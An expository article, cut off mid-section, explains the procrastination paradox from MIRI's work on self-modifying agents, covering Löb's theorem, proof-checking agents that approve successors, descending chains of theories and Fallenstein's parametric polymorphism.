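# The procrastination paradox: what finite horizons and discounting solve, and what they leave open

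## The button that is put off forever, and the terms needed to discuss it

The procrastination paradox is a problem in logic and decision theory about an agent that has a task with no deadline and trusts its own later decisions. The agent can find a good reason to leave the task for later, find the same reason again when later comes, and so never do the task, even though it never decided against it.

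Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the paradox in a 2013 technical report. A year later, his colleagues Fallenstein and Soares illustrated it with a button in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. An agent's only goal is to press the button, and it does not care when, so it fails only if it never presses. The steps go on forever, and at each one the agent can press or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces exactly the same choice at the next step.

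The agent considers doing nothing this time, and reasons roughly as follows:

1. At the next step the agent will either press the button or wait again.
2. If it presses, it reaches its goal.
3. If it waits, it will do so only because it has found an argument that the press will still come.
4. That argument will be correct, because the agent reasons correctly. So in this case too it reaches its goal.
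5. Either way the press comes, and waiting now does no harm.

So the agent waits. It faces exactly the same choice at the next step, so it waits again, and it never presses the button. The paradox gets its name because the agent resembles a person who always plans to do some piece of work later.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Each version of the agent has a reason to wait only if the next version's reason is good, and that reason has the same form. If there were a last time step, the agent would have to press the button then, and every earlier version would have been right to rely on it, but there is no last time step, so the button is never pressed.

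### Where the problem came from

The MIRI researchers originally wanted to know how a program that can rewrite itself could tell whether a rewrite is safe. Most formal models of an intelligent agent place the agent outside its environment. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, assumes that its future versions will keep maximising expected utility. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had proposed a model in which the agent is part of the world. Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that the agent's future versions are then part of its environment too, so the agent has to convince itself that they will behave well. It needs the same kind of justification for leaving its code alone as for a drastic redesign. "Successor" here therefore means whatever agent acts at the next step, whether it is a new agent or the same one, changed or unchanged. Each time the agent with the button waits, it is choosing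 a successor identical to itself.

According to the Arbital entry *Vinge's Principle*, an agent must approve a successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, what internal state it will be in or what it will do. The paper *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, argues that a self-improving agent has to reason about smarter successors abstractly, because predicting their actions in detail would require the agent to be as capable as they are. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue were in this position. They could not foresee its moves, or they would have been world-class players themselves, but they knew from its design that it searched for winning moves.

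An agent in the same position needs a general reason to approve its successor. An obvious candidate is that the successor reasons as the agent does and will act only on what it has shown to be good. The agent with the button relies on the same reason.

To make this precise, the MIRI researchers modelled agents that act on formal proofs. In the 2014 paper, an agent departs from a default action only when it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. Fallenstein and Soares concede that this is unrealistic for reasoning about the physical world. They defend it as a starting point because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's source code, and because they expect similar difficulties in frameworks without proofs. The button story supports this expectation to some extent, since it does not depend on a proof system, only on enough trust in the successor's reasoning.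 The problem is still under study. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask under what conditions agents keep their properties over time. They trace the difficulties in the earlier logical work to Löb's theorem and instead work with agents that maximise expected utility.

### Theories, proofs and consistency

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms with rules of proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. Induction says that if a property holds for zero, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every natural number. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is a much stronger theory and is sufficient for ordinary mathematics.

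A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, so a machine can check it. Here is a small proof in PA that 1 + 1 = 2, slightly abbreviated. One axiom for addition is that x plus the number after y equals the number after x + y. Since 1 is the number after 0, 1 + 1 is the number after 1 + 0. By another axiom, 1 + 0 = 1. So 1 + 1 is the number after 1, which is 2.

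Formulas and proofs are finite strings of symbols, and Kurt Gödel showed how to code them as numbers. The claim "PA proves this formula" then becomes a claim about numbers, which PA itself can express. Programs can be coded in the same way, so an agent using only arithmetic can prove things about a successor's program and about what that successor can prove.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1 is inconsistent, because PA already proves that 0 and 1 differ. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction, so an agent that relied on such a theory could justify any action.

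By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). PA, for example, does not prove "no proof in PA ends with 0 = 1". The theorem restricts only what a theory proves about itself, so ZFC can still prove that PA is consistent. ZFC cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything.

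### Soundness and nonstandard numbers

Consistency is not enough, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements about the ordinary natural numbers. A theory that proves only true ones is called sound. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent but not sound. The added axiom is false because PA is consistent. The enlarged theory is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

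A false axiom about numbers can be consistent with the true ones because the axioms can also describe other structures. A model of a theory is any structure in which its axioms hold. The intended model of PA is the standard numbers, 0, 1, 2 and so on, each of which can be reached from zero in finitely many steps. Other models contain further objects as well. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, an informal dialogue, discusses a simple case with three extra objects, A, B and C, arranged in a loop so that each comes after another. An axiom that no number equals itself plus three would exclude them, but PA doesn't need it because its induction principle excludes all such loops. Induction does not exclude every extra object, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every theory to which Gödel's first theorem applies has nonstandard models, with "infinite" elements that come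 after all the ordinary numbers. In a model of PA plus "PA is inconsistent", one of these elements serves as the code number of a proof of 0 = 1, which no ordinary number could do.

The same thing can happen with the button. A theory might prove, for each of the steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the agent does not press at that step, and also prove that the agent presses at some step. Any single proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the "does not press" results, so the theory can still be consistent. In the models of such a theory, the press happens at a nonstandard step, later than every step that anyone will live through. Gödel called theories without this defect ω-consistent. An agent that wants the button pressed in the real world therefore needs more than a consistent theory. Endless chains of theories that fully trust one another are never sound.

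### Löb's theorem and what it forbids

One theory trusts another for a class of statements if it proves that whatever the other theory proves in that class is true. For a single statement B, this means the first theory proves "if the other theory proves B, then B". Step 4 of the agent's reasoning is a special case of this trust, in which both theories are the same because the successor is the same agent.

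Löb's theorem concerns that case. It grew out of a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences that are equivalent to their own provability, which Martin Löb answered in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states that if PA proves "if PA proves B, then B", then PA proves B. The theorem extends to any theory that contains PA.

Everything PA proves is true, so every statement of the form "if PA proves B, then B" is true. But PA proves such a statement only when it also proves B, in which case the statement isn't needed to establish B. Taking B to be 0 = 1 gives Gödel's second theorem, because "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "PA is consistent".

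By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved "if this theory proves B, then B" for every B would prove every B. For an agent that chooses by proof, Fallenstein and Soares show that such a theory would prove every possible action to be at least as good as the default action, which would make the default the worst action available. So a consistent theory cannot prove that everything it proves is true, and an agent that uses one cannot approve a successor on the ground that the successor reasons as it does. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. The obstacle applies to small changes as well as large ones, since the agent cannot give this argument even for a successor with exactly its own standards of proof.

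### Goals whose failure shows, and goals whose failure does not

Some goals are easier to trust a successor with than others. Logicians classify statements by the words "all" and "some" in front of a condition that a finite computation can check, and this classification helps identify the easier goals.

A Π1 statement has the form "for all n, n has some property". Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* gives the example of an agent whose goal is to avoid destroying the world. If the world is computable, and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before time t, then a finite calculation settles whether the world still exists at t, and the goal becomes "for all t, the world exists at t". A goal that nothing bad ever happens is called a safety goal.

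If a Π1 statement is false, its condition fails for some particular number, and a finite calculation can show this. A theory containing basic arithmetic can carry out that calculation, so if it proves a false Π1 statement, it also proves that the statement fails for that number, and it contradicts itself. A consistent theory with basic arithmetic therefore proves no false Π1 statements. If an agent reasons by proof in such a theory, consistency is enough to ensure that any safety goal it proves is true, without assuming soundness.

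A Σ1 statement says that some number n has a given property. "The agent presses the button at some step" is one example. A single press shows that the statement is true, but no finite number of steps without a press can show that it is false, because the agent could still press the button at the next step. A goal of this kind, with no deadline, is called an eventual goal. The argument in the last paragraph does not apply to eventual goals, and a consistent theory can prove a false Σ1 statement, as PA plus "PA is inconsistent" does.

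A Σ2 statement has the form "for some n, for all m, a given condition holds of n and m", and observation may never show whether it is true or false. Suppose the goal is for a lamp to come on at some point and then stay on forever. A lamp that is on today may go out tomorrow, and one that is off today may come on tomorrow and never go out again.

### Horizons and discounting

A finite horizon, one of two common ways to bound an agent's concerns, limits the number of steps that count. If only the first ten steps count, the agent at the tenth has no successor to leave the button to, and ten observations are enough to show whether the agent presses it within ten steps.

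Discounting leaves the number of steps unlimited but gives later rewards less weight. The reward at step t, a number between 0 and 1, is multiplied by a weight γ_t, and the weights must have a finite sum. Most commonly, γ_t is γ to the power t, for some fixed γ below 1. With γ = 0.9 and steps counted from 0, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and they add up to 10. The steps after step 50 have a combined weight of less than 0.05, so rewards there can barely change the total. Weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not count as discounting in this sense, because their sum grows without limit even though they shrink towards zero.

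Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 when it presses the button and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Pressing now is worth 1, pressing at the next step is worth 0.9, and pressing at step 50 is worth about 0.005. A problem is undiscounted when a reward is worth the same whenever it arrives. In the original story, pressing is worth 1 at any step and never pressing is worth 0, so the agent can delay for any finite number of steps without losing any reward, as long as it eventually presses.

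An agent needs enough trust in its successors to approve even plainly good changes, but if it trusts them too much, it can approve waiting at every step and never do what it was putting off.

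## How trust in a successor's proofs licenses endless delay

The agent with the button reasons in everyday language, which can hide a mistake. Fallenstein and Soares built a formal model of an agent that acts only on proofs, then added the button. The model shows which step lets the agent wait forever and what the agent loses without that step.

### An agent that checks proofs before it acts

The agent makes one observation, o, and then takes one action, a, each from a finite set of possibilities. An action includes both what the agent does to the world, such as moving a robot's arm, and the internal state in which it leaves itself, so rewriting its own code counts as an action. A function EU(o, a), with values between 0 and 1, gives the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. The agent needs a definition of EU in the language of set theory so that it can prove things about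 EU, but it never has to calculate the function's values.

The agent has a fallback policy, a simple rule that gives a default action for every observation. "Do nothing" is one example. It also has a suggester, a program that looks for something better than the default. The suggester may be very capable, but nobody has to trust it. After each observation it returns either an error or an action a together with a formal proof, in some theory T, of this statement:

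EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

Fallenstein and Soares call this the target theorem. It states that the suggested action does at least as well as the default. A third component, the verifier, checks the proof. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise.

Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) point out in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* that the verifier can be short and simple even if the suggester is neither, so people only have to trust a small piece of code. More recently, Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes the same rule, accepting only changes that come with a proof, for software that can inspect and modify itself.

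The design is safe if everything T proves is true. The agent takes either the default action or an action that T proves to be at least as good, so it never does worse than the default. People who believe T can use this argument to justify building the agent, and the agent would like to use the same argument to justify its successor.

### Approving a successor of the same design

Suppose one of the available actions, a, leaves the agent with a new program that will make the next observation and choose the next action. This successor also has a fallback policy, a suggester and a verifier, and its verifier accepts proofs in a theory T′. To take action a, the agent needs a proof in T that a is at least as good as its own default. Four premises are enough:

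1. Action a is worth the average of what the successor's actions will be worth, weighted by the probability of each possible next observation. An extra term covers the chance that the successor never gets to observe and act in the normal way, for instance because something interferes with it.
2. If the successor always took its own default action, this average would be at least as high as the value of the agent's default action now.
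3. After any observation, the successor either takes its default action or takes one that T′ proves to be at least as good.
4. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the successor's default, then it really is.

By premises 3 and 4, the successor does at least as well as its own fallback policy, whatever it observes. So the average in premise 1 is at least as high as the average in premise 2, which is at least as high as the value of the agent's default. This is the target theorem for a.

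Suppose the agent's default action is worth 0.6. Action a installs a successor that will observe rain with probability 0.45, observe sunshine with probability 0.45, and break down with probability 0.1, which is worth 0. The successor's default action is worth 0.8 in rain and 0.6 in sunshine, so its fallback policy alone would achieve 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.63. If premise 4 holds, the successor's suggester can't make this worse, so the rewrite is worth at least 0.63. That is more than 0.6, so the agent can approve it.

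An agent can often prove the first three premises, which concern the environment and the successor's code. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, restates the proof for causal graphs, which are networks of variables that influence one another. The agent is one node in the network and can program another node. In this version the agent also has to prove that its action installs the successor's program. Soares first requires certainty, then relaxes this to allow for cosmic rays, unexpected failures and interference from other agents. His example is Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can build and program other robots. A robot that knows Botworld's rules well enough can prove that its action programs another robot as intended.

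Kumar and Fallenstein tried to build such an agent for Botworld with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. By 2017 they had a formal version of Botworld, a design for the agent and part of a proof that the design was correct. In the talk, they estimated that the rest would take four person-years, on top of the more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools. They considered the project feasible but identified the step from "the successor has a proof that this action is safe" to "this action is safe" as the problematic part of the argument.

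### The step that needs trust

That move is premise 4. Fallenstein and Soares assume it in a general form, as a schema with one instance for every property φ that the language of set theory can express:

T proves: for every number n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n).

Since observations and actions come from finite sets, the agent can code each observation-action pair as a number. It then defines φ as the property that taking the pair's action after its observation is at least as good as the successor's default.

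The agent may seem not to need this schema. There are finitely many possible observations, and the successor's suggester is deterministic, so the agent could run the successor on each observation and collect the proofs it produces. If T′ is the same theory as T, these are already proofs in T, and the agent can use them without trusting the successor.

But the agent would then have done all of its successor's thinking in advance, which is impossible if the successor is more capable or will have more time. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* therefore recommends that, in formal work, an agent should mention its successor's actions "only inside of quantifiers". The agent may use general statements about every observation and whatever action follows, but not a list of the actions. It then knows only that some proof will exist, and the schema lets it conclude that the result is true without seeing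 the proof.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) argues that an agent can accept another agent's judgement that one particular action is permissible, but that giving the other agent general permission to act is harder. A machine about to change its own code faces this harder problem, and it cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound. The paper suggests letting the other agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

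### The button in the model

The button needs only one possible observation, because the agent's situation is the same at every step. There are two actions, press and wait. The default is to press, and pressing is worth 1. If the agent waits, the same program chooses again at the next step, so waiting is worth whatever that choice is worth:

EU(press) = 1

EU(wait) = EU(the successor's action)

The successor uses the same theory, so T′ = T, and Fallenstein and Soares assume the trust schema for it. Suppose the suggester searches through all proofs up to some large fixed length and suggests waiting if it finds a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. Such a proof exists, and it runs as follows in T:

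1. Waiting is worth as much as the successor's action.
2. According to the successor's code, it either presses or takes an action that T proves to be at least as good as pressing.
3. If it presses, its action is worth 1.
4. If T proves that its action is at least as good as pressing, then by the trust schema this is true, and the action is again worth at least 1.
5. In both cases waiting is worth at least 1, so it is at least as good as pressing.

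The suggester finds this proof, the verifier accepts it, and the agent waits. The proof doesn't refer to the date, so it is just as valid at every later step, and each successor waits too.

The verifier permits waiting but does not require it. "Pressing is at least as good as pressing" is also provable, so the verifier would accept a suggestion to press. But the verifier's purpose was to make the agent safe with any suggester, including a bad one. With a suggester that always proposes waiting, the agent ends up with a utility of 0, when the default action would have achieved 1.

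This derivation is a special case of the general proof for successors, and its premises about the environment are all true. In particular, the successor's default is to press at the next step, which is worth as much as pressing now because the agent doesn't care when the button is pressed. If pressing one step later were worth only 0.9, the second premise of the general proof would require 0.9 to be at least 1, so the argument for waiting would fail even for an agent that trusted its successor completely.

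If the successor also waits, the equation for waiting becomes EU(wait) = EU(wait), which is true of any number. In the story, waiting is worth 1 if some later agent presses and 0 if none ever does, which fixes the value. The five steps still work with this definition, so T proves that waiting is worth at least 1. But T can also prove that the agent waits, because the agent's choice is the result of a finite computation. Every later agent is the same program in the same situation, so T can prove that they all wait and that waiting is therefore worth 0, which makes T inconsistent.

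Gödel's second incompleteness theorem predicts this result, because the trust schema makes T prove its own consistency.

The five steps never use a contradiction, and the informal version needs no formal theory, so the problem does not arise merely because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that waiting is harmless. Fallenstein and Soares also cite two other systems, both designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, in which the same argument causes trouble. One is an endless series of theories, each of which proves the next one sound. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses this system. The other uses probabilities instead of proofs.

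### What happens without the trust

Fallenstein and Soares then let both the agent and its successor use ZFC without the trust schema. The argument for waiting fails at its fourth step, because the agent can no longer conclude within ZFC that an action is at least as good as pressing the button just because ZFC proves that it is. The suggester finds no proof and returns an error, so the agent takes its default action, which is to press the button, at the first timestep.

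A better suggester could not change this if ZFC is consistent. Suppose it found a proof in ZFC that waiting is worth 1. The agent would wait, and so would every later agent. ZFC could prove this by tracing the agent's computation, so it would also prove that waiting is worth 0, which contradicts the first proof.

Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle can be seen as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox. The agent presses the button because it can't justify relying on a successor that reasons as it does.

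An agent using ZFC can't justify relying on such a successor in other situations either. In the example with rain and sunshine, it cannot prove by this argument that the rewrite is worth at least 0.63. For all it can prove, the successor might find a valid ZFC proof of something false and do something terrible as a result. The agent could approve a successor that had no suggester and always followed the new fallback policy, because that proof would not need premise 4. So it can hand over to a simple fixed rule, but not to an equally capable agent that works the same way.

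Fixing one of these problems without bringing back the other is hard because the good rewrite and the endless delay have the same proof. In both cases, the premises about the environment and the successor's code are true, and only the premise about trust is doubtful. Restoring that premise in full lets the agent approve the good rewrite, but also lets it approve waiting forever. A solution would have to let the agent trust successors that will do the work, but not a chain of successors in which none does. Fallenstein and Soares discuss partial solutions that limit the trust, either by using a weaker theory after each rewrite or by trusting only certain kinds of statement.

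Giving up formal proof does not remove the procrastination paradox. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But the probabilistic system that Fallenstein and Soares cite is subject to the paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

### The Gödel machine

The target theorem comes from an older design for a self-improving program. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a computer that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it proves the rewrite useful. It starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and a second program that searches for proofs, producing pairs of a possible rewrite and a proof about it. The machine carries out a rewrite when it has proved that doing so now has higher utility than leaving its code unchanged. A relaxed version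 requires only that the utility be at least as high.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber therefore argues that any rewrite that passes the test is globally optimal, meaning that making it now is better than waiting for an alternative. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this guarantee to a newer self-improvement scheme, which it proves equivalent to the Gödel machine.

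Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. Consistency is enough if the machine has a known, finite lifetime in a world it can compute exactly, because a finite calculation then settles which option has the higher utility. If the future is unlimited, the axioms may have to be sound, as they do for goals with no deadline.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as an agent with a suggester, a verifier, and a fallback policy of remaining the same Gödel machine. Even if its axioms are sound, the machine cannot prove that they are, and they show that this causes problems in two places.

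The trouble first appears when the machine considers rewriting itself into another Gödel machine with the same axioms. It has to show that the new machine's later rewrites will also be good, and for that it needs to trust proofs from its own theory. According to Schmidhuber's longer report, *Goedel Machines*, later rewrites won't be destructive because the machine makes the first rewrite only if it can prove it useful for all the later ones it leads to. This is what the machine has to prove, but the report's answer doesn't show that it can. The machine could restrict itself to successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

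Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and that in some artificial environments it would never prove any target theorem. The Löbian obstacle is a more serious limit because it also affects ordinary rewrites.

The comparison with the fallback policy also causes trouble, even if the rewrite is simple. Suppose a Gödel machine has the button, and its initial program does nothing. To press, it must prove that pressing now is strictly better than leaving its code unchanged. But if its axioms were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could find a "proof" in favour of any rewrite, including one that presses the button at the next step, which would also be worth 1. The machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent, so it cannot rule this out, and it never proves that pressing now is strictly better.

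The relaxed test solves this case because nothing is worth more than 1, so pressing is at least as good as any alternative. It helps much less when the machine has found a good action but cannot prove that it is the best. An inconsistent machine might happen to choose the best action, so the good action might still be worse than the fallback. The agent in Fallenstein and Soares's model avoids this second problem if its fallback is a simple action, such as pressing the button, whose value it can work out without trusting any proofs.

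## Finite chains of trust: a known bound and an unknown one

A consistent theory cannot prove itself sound, but it can prove a weaker theory sound. An agent can therefore approve a successor that uses a slightly weaker theory, and that successor can do the same in turn. Fallenstein and Soares call this the simplest way to rescue their argument for approving successors, and they take the idea from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper. Such a chain has to end, which is enough to get the agents to press the button, but it also means that they eventually cannot justify even harmless changes.

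### Seven rewrites

Let T0 be ZFC. T1 is ZFC plus the trust schema for T0, which is a set of axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 adds the same schema for T1, T3 adds it for T2, and so on. Each theory can prove the trust schema for every earlier theory, but not for itself.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that all these theories are consistent if a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is also the usual assumption for proving ZFC consistent. Such a cardinal is an infinite number so large that the sets below it form a model of ZFC with the ordinary natural numbers. Anything ZFC proves is true in this model, so the axioms that T1 adds are true in it too. Everything T1 proves is then true in the model, which makes the axioms of T2 true there, and so on. The same assumption therefore shows that every theory in the series is consistent, so T1,000,000 is no riskier than T1.

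Suppose an agent's verifier accepts proofs in T7, and a proposed successor's verifier accepts only proofs in T6. T7 supplies the premise about trust that the general argument for successors needs, so the agent can now approve the rewrite from the example with rain and sunshine. The new agent can approve a successor that uses T5, and so on. After seven rewrites, the verifier accepts only proofs in ZFC, and the agent can't use the argument again.

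The countdown applies even to an agent that has nothing else to change in its code. An agent with T7 cannot justify a successor that also uses T7, so it has to step down a level, here to T6, each time it wants to rely on its successor's proofs.

Fallenstein's earlier forum post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012) describes a game with the same countdown. The player starts with a score of 1. In each round an opponent shows the player a computer program, and the player can take the winnings and stop, double the score, or self-destruct and lose everything. If the player doubles, the program just shown makes the next choice. The opponent will cause self-destruction if it can. A player should therefore double only if the program will never self-destruct, will never accept a program that self-destructs, and so on. The game involves no comparison of expected utilities, only the question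 of which successors are safe.

Fallenstein's players use a series of theories that starts from PA instead of ZFC. The player with the seventh theory searches an enormous but finite number of its theorems and doubles if one of them states that the program is safe. It accepts the player with the sixth theory because it trusts that theory and can prove that the player accepts only programs the theory proves safe. It does not accept a copy of itself. Even if the opponent offers the players in descending order, the last one has no weaker theory in the series left to trust.

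### What the countdown costs

The countdown gets the agents to press the button. At step 0, an agent with T7 can press or wait and hand over to an agent with T6. It can prove that the next agent will either press or do something that T6 proves to be at least as good, so it may wait. The agents with T6 through T1 may wait for the same reason. The agent at step 7 has only ZFC and cannot justify waiting, so it presses. The seven earlier agents were right to wait, because the press they relied on did happen.

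The agent loses some mathematics with each rewrite. T7 proves that T6 is consistent, but T6 does not, so the agent that uses T6 lacks at least one theorem that its parent had. The lost theorems matter little for most purposes, since even the last agent has all of ZFC, but they are exactly the ones the agent would have needed to approve the next rewrite. Yudkowsky had asked in a talk how an AI could keep rewriting itself "without decreasing the amount of trust it had in math". The series of theories does not achieve this, and Fallenstein and Soares call it not particularly satisfactory.

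A designer could start the agent with a much higher theory, such as the one numbered 10 to the power 100, and no machine will run long enough to use that up. This is a fairly good practical answer, because the assumption about consistency is the same for every number. But it doesn't help with agents of equal standing. If agent A's theory trusted agent B's, and B's trusted A's, then A's theory would prove its own consistency through B's, and would therefore be inconsistent. So an agent with a higher theory can approve one with a lower theory, but two agents cannot approve each other in this way, and no agent can approve an exact copy of itself, however high the number. The number also has nothing to do with the agent's task, and reflects only how many times the designer expected the agent to need a successor.

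### Starting from an infinite ordinal

If seven is too few, a natural next step is to start from an infinite number. The ordinals continue the counting sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on past all the finite numbers. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and after all of these comes ω + ω.

The series of theories can continue past the finite numbers. Let Tω have all the axioms of T0, T1, T2 and so on. Tω trusts each of these theories because it contains the next one. The theory at ω + 1 adds trust in Tω itself.

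An agent with Tω can hand over to an agent with any finite-numbered theory, such as T1,000,000, but it has to pick one, because only finite numbers lie below ω. If it picks T1,000,000, its successors have a million rewrites left. The agent therefore fixes the length of the chain at its first rewrite, so the designer no longer has to.

An agent that starts at ω + 1 can put off this choice by handing over to an agent with Tω, which may know more about how many rewrites the task will take. A chain that starts at ω + ω allows two choices. The first agent steps down to some ω + n, which allows n rewrites before the chain reaches ω, and then one of its successors makes the second choice. Larger ordinals allow more such choices, and some let the agents decide along the way how many more there will be.

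Every nonempty collection of ordinals has a smallest member. If a chain of agents went down through the ordinals forever, its ordinals would have no smallest member, because each would be followed by a smaller one. So every such chain is finite, even if nobody can say at the start how long it will be.

A single step can also lose more strength than before. Going from T7 to T6 removes trust in one theory. Going from Tω to T1,000,000 removes trust in infinitely many, from T1,000,000 upwards, and no later agent in the chain can recover that trust.

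### The missing base case

The countdown from seven and the descent through the ordinals both work because neither can go on forever. Mathematicians call an order well-founded if it has no infinite descending chain. If each agent may wait only by handing over to an agent lower in some well-founded order, and an agent with no acceptable successor presses the button, then some agent will always end up pressing it.

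Suppose, for contradiction, that there are agents such that the button is never pressed once they take over. Because the order is well-founded, at least one of these agents has no other such agent below it. This agent doesn't press the button, so it hands over to a lower agent. But the lower agent isn't one of these agents, so the button is eventually pressed, which is a contradiction.

The original argument for waiting supplies only the inductive step of this proof. It shows that if the next agent's reason for waiting is good, then this agent's reason is good too. It has no base case, because every agent relies on a later one to press the button. In the formal model, the same gap appeared as the equation EU(wait) = EU(wait). Similarly, a program that calculates a value by calling itself on exactly the same input never returns an answer. It would return one if every call used a smaller input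 and the program had a fixed answer for the smallest.

If the world has a last step, the number of steps remaining provides the order, and working backwards from the deadline is a special case of this proof. Otherwise, the first agent can choose an order and build it into its successors, as a person might resolve to postpone a task at most three times.

This seems to explain correctly what goes wrong with the button, but as a remedy it rules out too much, because it also limits harmless chains of successors. Suppose an agent operates the gates of a dam and has to prevent a flood for as long as the dam stands. It has no final act to perform, and there is no reason for its hundredth successor to have less freedom than its first. A well-founded order would still make it run out of successors it could approve. A chain with no fixed end, in which every agent used the same theory, would suit this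 kind of task better.

### A countdown from an unnamed number

One way to get such a chain is to let a program recognise its own source code. In Fallenstein's game, a player could accept any program that it can prove equivalent to itself, and would then accept copies of itself forever. In the discussion of the post, Yudkowsky objected that the approaches of this kind that he and Herreshoff had considered treated changing oneself differently from acting on the world. A copy that the agent built out of transistors would be an ordinary object in its environment and would not get the special treatment. Fallenstein wanted general reasoning that would recognise an indefinitely long series of variants as safe.

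Fallenstein proposed keeping the countdown but leaving its starting point unspecified. The first proof, in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, had a mistake. A second post, *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* (2012), gave a simpler theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included the method in their 2013 paper under Fallenstein's name for it, parametric polymorphism.

The theory, Tκ, starts with PA and adds a new symbol, κ, for a natural number. No axiom says which number it is. For every formula C, Tκ has an axiom of this form:

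If κ > 0 and Tκ proves C(κ), then C(κ − 1).

For example, suppose Tκ proves that a program is safe for κ steps. If κ is not 0, the axiom then lets us conclude that the program is safe for κ − 1 steps. Gödel's coding of proofs as numbers allows the theory's axioms to refer to the theory itself. C may also contain a variable, such as the code number of a program. Fallenstein left the variable out of the second post and then noticed that the argument needed it, because the agent has to reason about every program it might accept, not just one.

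Tκ is sound whatever number κ names. The proof is by induction on that number.

If κ names 0, every added axiom is vacuously true because its condition, κ > 0, is false. The axioms of PA are also true, so everything Tκ proves is true.

Now suppose that everything Tκ proves is true when κ names n, and let κ name n + 1 instead. Take the added axiom for some formula C. If Tκ does not prove C(κ), the axiom is true because its condition fails. If Tκ does prove C(κ), then C(n) is true by assumption. The axiom's conclusion, C(κ − 1), is also C(n), because κ now names n + 1. So the axiom is true in both cases, and the induction is complete.

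Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because the schema gives Tκ only limited trust in its own proofs. Taking C to be 0 = 1 gives only "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". Tκ can't go on to prove its own consistency this way, because κ might be 0 and so Tκ can't prove that κ > 0. Adding an axiom that excludes 0, and applying the same schema to the enlarged theory's own proofs, would let the enlarged theory prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it would then be inconsistent.

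For the same reason, Tκ is no stronger than PA for statements that don't mention κ. If Tκ proves such a statement, replacing κ with 0 throughout the proof gives a proof in PA, because each added axiom then begins "if 0 > 0" and PA can already prove it. The agents in the chain can therefore prove the same statements of ordinary arithmetic after each rewrite, but only those that PA can prove.

### How a parent approves a child with the same theory

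In the game, call a program safe for n steps if it cannot lead to self-destruction within n rounds, whether by its own choice or through the programs it accepts. The agent looks for a proof in Tκ that the program on offer is safe for κ steps. It accepts the program if it finds one and takes its winnings otherwise. Tκ can prove that this agent is itself safe for κ steps:

1. If κ is 0, there are no rounds in which anything could go wrong.
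2. If κ is greater than 0, consider the first round. According to its code, the agent never self-destructs. It either takes the winnings, which ends the game safely, or accepts some program p.
3. If it accepts p, then Tκ proves that p is safe for κ steps.
4. By the added axiom, p is safe for κ − 1 steps.
5. One safe round followed by κ − 1 safe rounds makes κ safe rounds.

The agent can therefore find the proof it needs to accept a copy of itself when the opponent offers one. The copy also uses the full Tκ, so it can accept a further copy for the same reason.

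The five steps use the fact that the agent acts only on proofs in Tκ, but they don't depend on how many proofs it searches. The agent can therefore accept a successor that searches much further than it does, without knowing which programs that successor will accept.

An argument from outside the theory shows how the chain can be endless without any theory trusting itself. We can check that the first agent is safe for seven rounds by reading its proof with κ as 7, the proof about its successor with κ as 6, and so on down to 0. We can check a million rounds by reading the same proofs with κ starting at a million. Since this works for every number, the agent is safe in every round. Fallenstein compares this with polymorphic functions in programming, which accept more than one type of data. The function that returns its input unchanged can even take itself as input, if it is read as having one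 type as the function and another as the input. The proofs in Tκ can likewise be read at many levels of the old series of theories.

### The button again

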